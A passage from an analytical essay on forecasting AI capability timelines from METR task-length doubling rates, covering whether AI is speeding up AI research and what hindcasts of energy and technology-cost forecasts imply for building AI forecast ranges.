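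The three-month disagreement about the doubling time has become an 18-month disagreement about the date, because the three months are added at each of the six doublings. The two dates would be three months apart for a threshold one doubling away and three years apart for a threshold twelve doublings away. The errors in the EIA's electricity projections built up in much the same way.

METR's recent figures are close to the faster of these rates. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. An analysis of a later METR update, *METR Time Horizons*, found a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and Newsroom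 America gives four months for the plot that METR has just replaced.

The table applies these rates to a longer stretch of almost seven doublings. It starts at 16 hours, the highest level METR considered reliable in May 2026, and ends at 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

| Doubling time | Basis | Months from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Trend from 2019 to early 2025 | 49 |
| 4.4 months | 2025, up to August | 31 |
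| 4 months | METR's plot before the November update | 28 |
| 3.5 months | Recent models in the later analysis | 24 |

Counting from May 2026, the dates range from spring 2028 to mid-2030. The difference comes entirely from which years are included in the trend.

A single model's result is very weak evidence about the rate of growth. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a task length of 24 hours by the end of the year. The best system at the time was at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Weeks later METR published the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, a model released two and a half months after the previous leader. The two point estimates imply a doubling every two months, but the interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, allows for anything from almost no growth to a doubling every three weeks.

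An error in the level of the series matters less for distant dates than an error in its growth rate, because it shifts near and distant dates by the same amount. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human completion times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those completion times could shift every task length by a factor of 2.3 up or down. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the doubling time is four months. The analysis could not test for the bias that would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals. In that case the doubling time itself could be wrong, and the date error would grow with the distance to the threshold.

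The threshold is usually the most uncertain part. In the first example, suppose that the capability in question might need anything from 32-hour to 512-hour tasks instead of exactly 128. That is between four and eight doublings, so the range of 24 to 42 months widens to between 16 and 56. If $n$ is the number of doublings to go, and the errors in $n$ and $d$ are independent and not too large, the standard deviation of the waiting time is approximately

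$$\sigma_T \approx \sqrt{n^2\sigma_d^2+d^2\sigma_n^2}$$

If six doublings remain, give or take two, and each takes 5.5 months, give or take 1.5, the forecast date is uncertain by about 14 months either way. If the threshold were known exactly, the uncertainty would be nine months.

The uncertainty is even larger for AGI, because one person might think it requires completing month-long projects and another might think it requires ten-year ones. The longer threshold is 120 times the shorter one, which adds 28 months to the forecast at a four-month doubling time and 48 months at a seven-month one. Better measurement of current systems can't reduce this part of the error.

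A similar gap separates METR's tasks from ordinary work. METR's older tasks were self-contained, with success criteria that a computer could check, and METR expects task lengths to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Each gap is a little over five doublings, so at a four-month doubling time, a forecaster would have to add about 20 months to get the date for real research work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied, which would lengthen the delay.

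Analysts inferred the METR-scale estimates in Naam's comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of measuring them directly. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, and part of the gap could come from converting that score to METR's scale. The companies' tasks and scoring also differ from METR's. But even a tenfold gap would be more than three doublings.

The range of plausible arrival dates also tends to stretch further on the late side than on the early side. If a capability is six doublings away and progress runs at two doublings a year, it arrives in three years. At three doublings a year it would arrive one year earlier, but at one doubling a year it would arrive three years later. A forecaster whose uncertainty about growth is the same in both directions should therefore give the date a wider margin on the late side.

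### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

These calculations all assume a constant doubling time, which may no longer be reasonable if AI is speeding up AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence on this. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they had employee surveys and data on unreleased models, but not unrestricted access to the company's systems.

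METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speedup covers only well-specified tasks, and its baseline is the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

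The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is important because outsiders can't easily explain it. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Lewis's objection also applies, because "twice as fast" here means twice as many index points a year, and nobody can be sure that a point means the same improvement at the top of the index as lower down.

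METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors had a larger role in late 2025. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it, so the redactions may not hide a decisive case.

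Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would also fit a single large jump at Claude Mythos with otherwise unchanged growth, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. The difference greatly affects forecast dates. Suppose a threshold is seven doublings away at four months each, or 28 months. A single jump worth two doublings cuts the wait to 20 months, while a lasting doubling of the pace cuts it to 14. If the threshold is fourteen doublings away, the jump still cuts only eight months from the wait, but the faster pace cuts 28.

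Cotra asks how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace. In logarithms, effective compute grows at the rate $g_c+g_a$, where $g_c$ is the growth rate of physical compute and $g_a$ that of algorithmic efficiency. If physical compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must now improve at a rate $g_a'$ that satisfies

$$g_c+g_a'=2(g_c+g_a), \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{g_a'}{g_a}=2+\frac{g_c}{g_a}$$

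If compute contributed 50% to 100% as much as algorithms in the past, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about how much of the speedup comes from AI. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labor.

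Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which seems to agree, though self-reported productivity is weak evidence. The calculation would also give a very different answer if experiments mattered more than labor.

### What could slow progress down

Compute for experiments is the most direct limit on this feedback. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the project's speed. Each further improvement also takes more work, so, as Cotra notes, researchers who become ten times faster have to keep getting faster to maintain the new pace of progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its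 analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers have to take this largely on trust.

Electricity is a slower constraint. The IEA's projection implies that data centers' electricity use will grow about 15% a year from 2024 to 2030. Training compute was growing at least fourfold a year, and six years at that pace would multiply it by about 4,000. Developers can devote a larger share of data centers to training and buy more efficient chips, but those steps probably can't make up a difference of that size for long.

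The case for a money limit is weaker in the short run. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. Growth that fast can pay for a lot of compute, but it can't continue for long. Two more years of eightfold growth would take the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic reached in July to $6.4 trillion, roughly a fifth of the US economy.

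A shortage of suitable training data could limit some abilities but not others. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system practices tasks and learns from its successes. This works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark whose setup has not been a focus of this training, but it had only one year of earlier data, which was too little for a firm conclusion.

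Reinforcement learning may also have grown quickly because it started small. Suppose it uses 5% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share reaches 78% after three years, and it can't keep outgrowing the total after that. One trend drawn in *METR Time Horizons* shows growth slowing back to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. There is little sign of that so far, since METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

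Developers could also choose to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on September 12, while METR was still studying the company.

The date formula can allow for acceleration or a slowdown if each doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before:

$$T=d\,(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1})=d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

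If seven doublings remain and the first takes four months, a constant pace gives a total of 28 months. The total is 21 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last ($r = 0.9$), and 38 if each takes 10% more. For fourteen doublings, the constant pace gives 56 months, the quickening pace 31 and the slowing pace 112. With $r = 0.9$ the total never exceeds 40 months however many doublings remain, so that assumption must break down eventually. A forecaster who had seen only the first two doublings would have to distinguish a total of 7.6 months under the quickening pace from 8.4 under the slowing one, a much finer difference than current measurements of task length can detect.

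## Trials of better forecasting practice, and which practices suit AI

Current measurements often don't show whether a trend is speeding up or slowing down, so an AI forecaster needs a range wide enough to reflect that uncertainty and a simple rule to check the forecast against. Energy researchers have tried several ways of producing both. Most of their tests are hindcasts, in which they apply a method using only data from before a past date, then compare its forecast with what happened.

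### Ranges built from past errors

In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested whether the EIA's past errors could be used to build the uncertainty ranges that the AEO lacks. They built ranges for 18 quantities, including fuel prices, coal production and electricity sales, from the errors of 1985 to 2002. They then tested them on the 2003 to 2014 editions, leaving out 2009 because the EIA had revised that year's Reference case without revising the side cases.

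The simplest method assumes that the next error is a random draw from past errors at the same horizon. If a tenth of past five-year projections were more than 8% too high, the method gives a new one a one-in-ten chance of being that far off in the same direction. This carries any past bias forward, so the researchers also tried a version that shifts all the errors so that their median is zero. Two other methods put a bell curve around the Reference case. One sets the curve's width from the spread of past errors, while the other uses how much the quantity itself has changed over periods as long as the projection's horizon, and so needs no record of past forecasts.

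Kaack and colleagues compared the methods using the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards a forecaster for putting probability close to the outcome and penalizes needless vagueness. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and $y$ is the outcome, the score is

$$E|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

and lower is better. For a forecast that is a single number, the second term is zero and the score is just the size of the error. A forecaster who says exactly 100 scores 0 if the outcome is 100 and 10 if it is 110. Someone who gives even odds to 90 and 110 scores 5 in both cases, which is a better bet if errors of 10 are common.

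On average, only 14% of outcomes at horizons of two to nine years fell between the EIA's highest and lowest published cases. If the errors followed a bell curve centered on the Reference case, a range would have to be about seven times as wide as the published one to hold 80% of outcomes.

The bell curve based on past errors ranked first for 9 of the 18 quantities and beat the published cases for all of them. The shifted list of errors ranked first for four quantities, the bell curve based on historical changes for three, and the unshifted list for two. The second-best method scored within 3% of the best for 11 of the quantities, so having some reasonable range mattered much more than choosing the best one.

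The EIA may not have meant its side cases to hold a particular share of outcomes, since each changes only one or two assumptions. Kaack and colleagues therefore also tested a wider bell curve, whose standard deviation was the distance from the Reference case to the farthest side case. The best of the error-based methods still did clearly better than this curve for every quantity except petroleum consumption.

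The method is easy to apply. In their data, ten-year projections of electricity sales had errors with a standard deviation of 8.0%, so a projection of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours would have an 80% interval from about 3,630 to 4,460 billion. For inflation-adjusted oil prices, the ten-year standard deviation is 0.865 in logs, so a projection of $80 a barrel would have an 80% interval from about $26 to $242. An interval that wide wouldn't help someone pick a single price, but it would show why they shouldn't pick one.

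The test had only 11 editions to score at the shortest horizons and five at nine years, and neighboring editions tend to have similar errors. Kaack and colleagues treated the scores as independent when they calculated statistical significance, so their confidence levels are probably too high. A better score also doesn't prove that an 80% interval would have contained 80% of outcomes. The 18 quantities didn't include solar or wind power, for which the EIA had little forecasting history and then made some of its largest percentage errors.

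In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, Agovic (2026) applied the same four methods to the EIA's monthly short-term forecasts from 2004 to 2024. For these forecasts, the lists of actual errors generally beat the bell curves, which understated the chance of extreme price spikes. The difference may come from the amount of data. Twenty years of monthly forecasts include enough rare spikes to show how often they happen, while about 30 yearly editions may include only one or two. A bell curve is a sensible choice for a short record, but its users should expect more large surprises than it implies.

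### Why a flat line won and bias correction failed

Kaack and colleagues also compared the Reference case with a flat persistence forecast, which was more accurate for 10 of the 18 quantities.

That is a poor result for a model as elaborate as NEMS, but the period tested explains much of it. Electricity sales and total energy use stopped growing during those years, while the EIA kept projecting growth. In the 1990s, when both were growing, a flat line would probably have been less accurate than the EIA's projections. A straight line through the last seven years of data also beat the Reference case for eight quantities, but the researchers chose seven years because it worked best over the test period, which gave the line an unfair advantage.

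Correcting the projections for past bias made them worse for 16 of the 18 quantities. The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose past projections were too high by $b$ on average, so a forecaster lowers the new ones by $b$. If the new projections would have been too high by $\mu$ on average without the correction, the average squared error changes by

$$b^2-2b\mu$$

The correction therefore helps only if $\mu$ is greater than $b/2$. It still helps if the bias shrinks by almost half, but it adds error if the bias disappears or changes sign.

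A bias can easily change sign, as it did in the EIA's forecasts of electricity sales and coal prices. The correction helped only for coal production and household energy use, where the old bias continued, and nobody in 2002 could have identified those two in advance.

Past errors were a better guide to the size of future errors than to their direction. This makes sense if size depends on a market's volatility, which changes slowly, while direction depends on which surprise comes next.

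### Hindcasts of technology costs

Technologies that improve quickly are a closer comparison for AI than mature quantities such as electricity sales. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many chemicals, and tested a very simple way of forecasting those costs.

Their method treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the log of the cost in year $t$, then

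$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The shocks accumulate, so a year of unusually fast progress permanently lowers the expected path instead of being followed by a return to the old trend line. To forecast $h$ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest log cost and adds $h$ times the average change over the past $m$ years.

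The forecast can go wrong because new shocks arrive and because the forecaster has only estimated the trend. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error is

$$K^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

apart from a further adjustment for having to estimate $K$. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the error in the trend. With five years of history, the trend error accounts for two-thirds of the variance ten years ahead. With sixteen years, it accounts for less than 40%. The formula has the same shape as the one that fitted the EIA's electricity errors, but here the forecaster can calculate the range before making a single mistake.

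Farmer and Lafond tested this by making every forecast the data allowed, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes. That produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. A year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. Once they adjusted the model for this, its ranges matched the errors well.

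The match is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of that link between years to fit the same errors. Averaging separate estimates for each technology gave a much weaker link, which they tested and rejected. But they adjusted only one number for thousands of forecasts, and the fit held across 20 forecast horizons.

Solar panels, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the cost had fallen by about 10% a year over the previous 33 years, with yearly shocks of about 15%. Extending that trend gives a cost of about $0.15 per watt in 2030. The adjustment for linked shocks raises the chance of panels costing more in 2030 than in 2013 from about 1% to about 5%, the figure that Farmer and Lafond published.

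*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this approach with Wright's law, under which cost depends on cumulative production $z$ instead of time:

$$c=c_0\,z^{-w}$$

Wright's law, under which each doubling of production multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, did only slightly better. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. They predict nearly the same costs when production grows exponentially, so averaging them gives a forecaster little protection against error.

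### Objections to the technology hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil, gasoline and nuclear power, because the data did not show a clear fall in cost. In their records, the cost of nuclear power rose by more than 10% a year. They based these decisions on each technology's full history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. In 1962, for example, American officials would have put nuclear power among the improving technologies.

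Farmer and Lafond report that their results don't depend much on which data they include. But the forecaster still has to guess which group a new technology belongs to, and *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

Way and colleagues applied a version of Wright's law with error ranges to solar and wind power, batteries, and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Most later costs for the first three fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate, though their ranges were also very wide because the technology's record was short and volatile.

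Nine teams used official models that combine energy, the economy and the climate to make 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The actual rate was 15%. Over ten years, systems become 23% cheaper at the average projected rate and 80% cheaper at the actual rate.

Way and colleagues partly blame limits that modelers added by hand, such as minimum costs for solar systems that actual costs then repeatedly fell below. Their best evidence for the simpler method is a published 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs that used Wright's law. It was far more accurate than the official projections, and nobody could have tuned it to the outcome.

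But the hindcasts tested only part of the problem, because Way and colleagues applied Wright's law to the amounts of solar and wind power that the world later built. A forecaster in 2010 didn't have those numbers, and the IEA got the amount of solar power wrong. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%. Costs then fall by 52% if total production grows tenfold, but by only 20% if it doubles. A forecaster with a perfect cost curve and the IEA's forecast of flat additions would therefore have predicted expensive solar power too. Way and colleagues acknowledge that they forecast costs for a given deployment and do not forecast deployment.

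Forecasts of deployment based on data can also go wrong. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) found overfitting, selective use of data and arbitrary assumptions in several recent models, and examined one forecast of solar and wind growth in detail. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolyzers, shows that several defensible cost curves lead to quite different projections even when they share the same learning rate.

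### Experts compared with statistical models

Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' cost forecasts with those of simple models in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They took experts' past estimates for six energy technologies, generated forecasts from the same periods with Wright's law and with time trends, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. CMCC is a research center whose joint institute took part in the study.

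The expert and model forecasts both underestimated progress in five of the six cases, but the model forecasts reflected their uncertainty more accurately. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers six related technologies and horizons of at most ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that models usually outperform experts.

Experts may also revise their views sharply once they see new data. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be 50% lower than specialists had predicted in 2015. The new forecast may be right, but a revision that large in five years is hard to reconcile with narrow ranges in the original survey.

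A promising alternative to asking experts to guess future prices is to ask them about things they can judge now. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation had to be customized. The researchers then used the historical record of similar technologies to turn the answers into a range of likely cost declines. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. These are only three technologies, and their histories were already well known.

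### What forecasting organizations can publish

Some remedies change what an organization publishes and can be used with any forecasting method. Kaack and colleagues recommended that the EIA report the standard deviation of its past errors. The agency included tables of these standard deviations in its 2022 audit but replaced them with charts in the 2026 edition.

There is little evidence that audits make later projections more accurate. Researchers who checked the editions up to about 2002 saw no clear improvement, though the audits were still new then. The better argument for audits is that they help users, who can put a range around a new projection if the old projections and their outcomes are easy to find, even if the forecaster hasn't improved.

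Documenting assumptions helps in a similar way. Fischer and colleagues could separate the EIA's modeling errors from its errors about GDP and oil prices only because the agency had published its assumptions about both. Without published assumptions, a critic can see that a projection failed but can't tell which part to fix.

An agency could also publish a best estimate beside its fixed-law case. The EIA already does something like this for the next two years, through the forecasts in its monthly outlook. No trial has tested the practice at longer horizons, but the reasoning behind it is sound. In the earlier example of a solar tax credit that Congress will probably renew, the fixed-law case shows 60 units and the best estimate is 92. Publishing both would give Congress the baseline it needs and make readers less likely to mistake that baseline for a forecast. This would be politically difficult,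 because an energy agency would have to put a probability on a vote in Congress. An outside panel could supply that probability so that the agency isn't blamed for it.

### Which practices suit AI

All of these practices depend on conditions that energy forecasters take for granted and AI forecasters often can't.

| Practice | Evidence from energy and technology costs | Precondition | Verdict for AI |
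|---|---|---|---|
| Interval from past errors | Beat the EIA's published cases for all 18 quantities | Many resolved forecasts of one quantity, with errors of stable size | Too early for capabilities; feasible later for revenue and electricity use |
| Persistence baseline | Beat the Reference case for 10 of 18 quantities | A quantity that changes slowly | Good for jobs and output; too weak for capabilities |
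| Trend baseline | Ranges matched the errors for 53 improving technologies | A stable unit and several years of data | Use now, with a wide range |
| Correction for past bias | Made 16 of 18 quantities worse | A bias that lasts | Avoid, unless its cause is known and still present |
| Expert estimates | Less accurate than simple models for most of six technologies | Experts with a scored record | Use beside a trend baseline |
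| Published retrospectives | Made error-based ranges possible; no clear gain in accuracy | Archived forecasts and consistent definitions | Start now |
| Best estimate beside a fixed-assumption case | Logical, but untested at long range | Stated assumptions | Start now |

Error-based intervals need the most data. Kaack and colleagues had 31 past errors for each quantity at a two-year horizon and 19 at a twelve-year horizon. No AI capability has a comparable record. Revenue, electricity use and training compute are better candidates because a dollar or a kilowatt-hour will mean the same thing in 2030. If forecasters ask the same questions about them every year, they could have useful ranges within a decade, though those ranges would still rest on few long-range errors.

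The right simple baseline depends on how fast a quantity changes. National employment barely changes in most years, so anyone who forecasts a large effect from AI should have to beat a forecast of no change. That baseline is too weak for task length. If task length doubles every four months, a forecast of no change is too low by a factor of eight after one year, so beating it doesn't show forecasting skill.

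A fairer test is to compare forecasts with a baseline that extends the current trend. In spring 2026, the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. It would have reached about 6 hours if it had doubled every four months, as task length at 50% success, the usual measure, was doing. Publishing that figure beside the panel's median would have let readers see the following January whether the experts had predicted better than a simple extrapolation.

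Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more history, up to the 16 years they tested, which suggests fitting the longest trend available. For AI task length, however, the longest trend has recently done worse than the latest one because progress sped up. One acceleration is not enough to overturn a result from 53 technologies, so forecasters would do well to publish both trends and track which one forecasts better.

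The objections to the technology hindcasts also apply to AI. Researchers extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete partly because it turned out to follow a smooth curve, while benchmarks that stalled or behaved erratically attract fewer forecasts. A fair hindcast would start from every measure that people were following at the time. A model that predicts capability from training compute is only partly tested if the researcher gives it the compute that developers later used, because a forecaster also has to predict spending, chip supply and efficiency. Cotra's biological anchors model shows that an error in one of these can dominate the result.

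Experts are more valuable in forecasting AI than the energy results suggest. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts did better than superforecasters on several AI questions, though they still underestimated progress. Sievert's approach could be adapted to AI by asking researchers how easily a computer can check a task or how much feedback the task provides, and then looking at how fast systems have improved on similar tasks. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the necessary benchmark records already exist.

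### A two-year range for task length

Putting an error-based interval around an actual AI forecast shows both how the method works and how little data there is. Start from 16 hours in May 2026, the longest task length that METR then considered reliable. If it keeps doubling every four months, there will be six doublings in two years, which gives

$$16 \times 2^6 = 1{,}024 \text{ hours}$$

by May 2028, or roughly half a working year.

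Next we need past errors from the same rule, which is to extend the current trend for two years. The public figures allow one rough hindcast. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2024 had extended the seven-month doubling time that METR later found for the period since 2019. Two years at that pace is 3.4 doublings. By ryan_greenblatt's estimates, the doubling time was actually about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. If the second rate lasted through December, there were 4.7 doublings. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 2.4, a log error of −0.87. (This is slightly generous to the forecaster, because METR's trend includes data from 2024.)

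Now suppose that errors follow a bell curve in logs, centered on zero, and that 0.87 is their typical size. With a long record, an 80% interval extends 1.28 times that distance on each side. With a single past error, though, we hardly know the typical size, because the one we saw might have been unusually small. Student's t distribution allows for this by raising the multiplier:

| Independent past errors | Multiplier for an 80% interval | Range for May 2028 |
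|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08 | 70 to 15,000 hours |
| 5 | 1.48 | 280 to 3,700 hours |
| 31 | 1.31 | 330 to 3,200 hours |

The last two rows assume that the additional errors will have the same typical size. We have only one past error today, so we can justify only the first range, which runs from less than two working weeks to more than seven working years. That range is nearly useless for planning.

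Five errors would make the range far narrower, and going from five to 31 would narrow it only a little more. But the five have to be independent. Collecting five independent errors from two-year forecasts could take ten years, because forecasts made every month would all have missed the same acceleration.

Borrowing errors from other technologies doesn't solve the problem. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger yearly shocks. For something that doubles every four months, their fitted line implies shocks of about 1.6 in logs, which would make the range even wider than the one in the first row. But shocks of that size are almost twice those for DNA sequencing, the fastest improver in their data, so this estimate extends the line well beyond anything they tested.

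A change in the test could throw the forecast off even if we had a perfect set of past errors. METR has already replaced the suite that produced the starting figure. Costa's comparison of two earlier versions implies that six doublings on the older one would appear as about 7.2 on the newer. The extra 1.2 doublings would more than double the result, an effect about as large as the entire error in the hindcast.

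The starting level is uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that two forecasters who agree about growth could start several doublings apart. Errors from 2024 and 2025 may also be too small to represent the next two years. If AI is now speeding up its own development, progress could exceed the forecast by more than those errors suggest, and a funding slump could make it fall short by more. The bell curve gives these two possibilities equal probability, which is a guess.

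One past forecast that was too low by a factor of 2.4 is not enough reason to raise the central forecast by that full factor. By the rule for bias corrections, doing so would reduce the expected squared log error only if the new forecast would otherwise be too low by a factor of more than about 1.5 on average. The new forecast already includes part of the correction because it uses the faster four-month trend.

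### Records worth starting now

AI forecasters can adopt the publishing practices without waiting for more data. A useful archive would record each forecast's date, the exact quantity and test version, several quantiles, and the baseline the forecaster hopes to beat. It would also list the assumptions about investment and regulation, with the probability that each fails. A forecaster who writes "1,024 hours if the trend holds" could add an all-things-considered median, labeled so that readers can distinguish the two.

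Forecasters should set audit dates in advance so that they don't grade themselves mainly after dramatic results. An audit every January would also cover years in which little happened. The *AI 2027* team and Jacob Steinhardt have both graded their own forecasts in public, so forecasters could do this without a new institution if they kept to a schedule and were willing to report dull results.

Evaluators can help by running both the old and new test suites on the same systems whenever they change suites. Costa's calculation calls for roughly 31 systems, which would be manageable to test. Closed models have to be tested before the companies retire them, because outsiders can't run the tests afterward.
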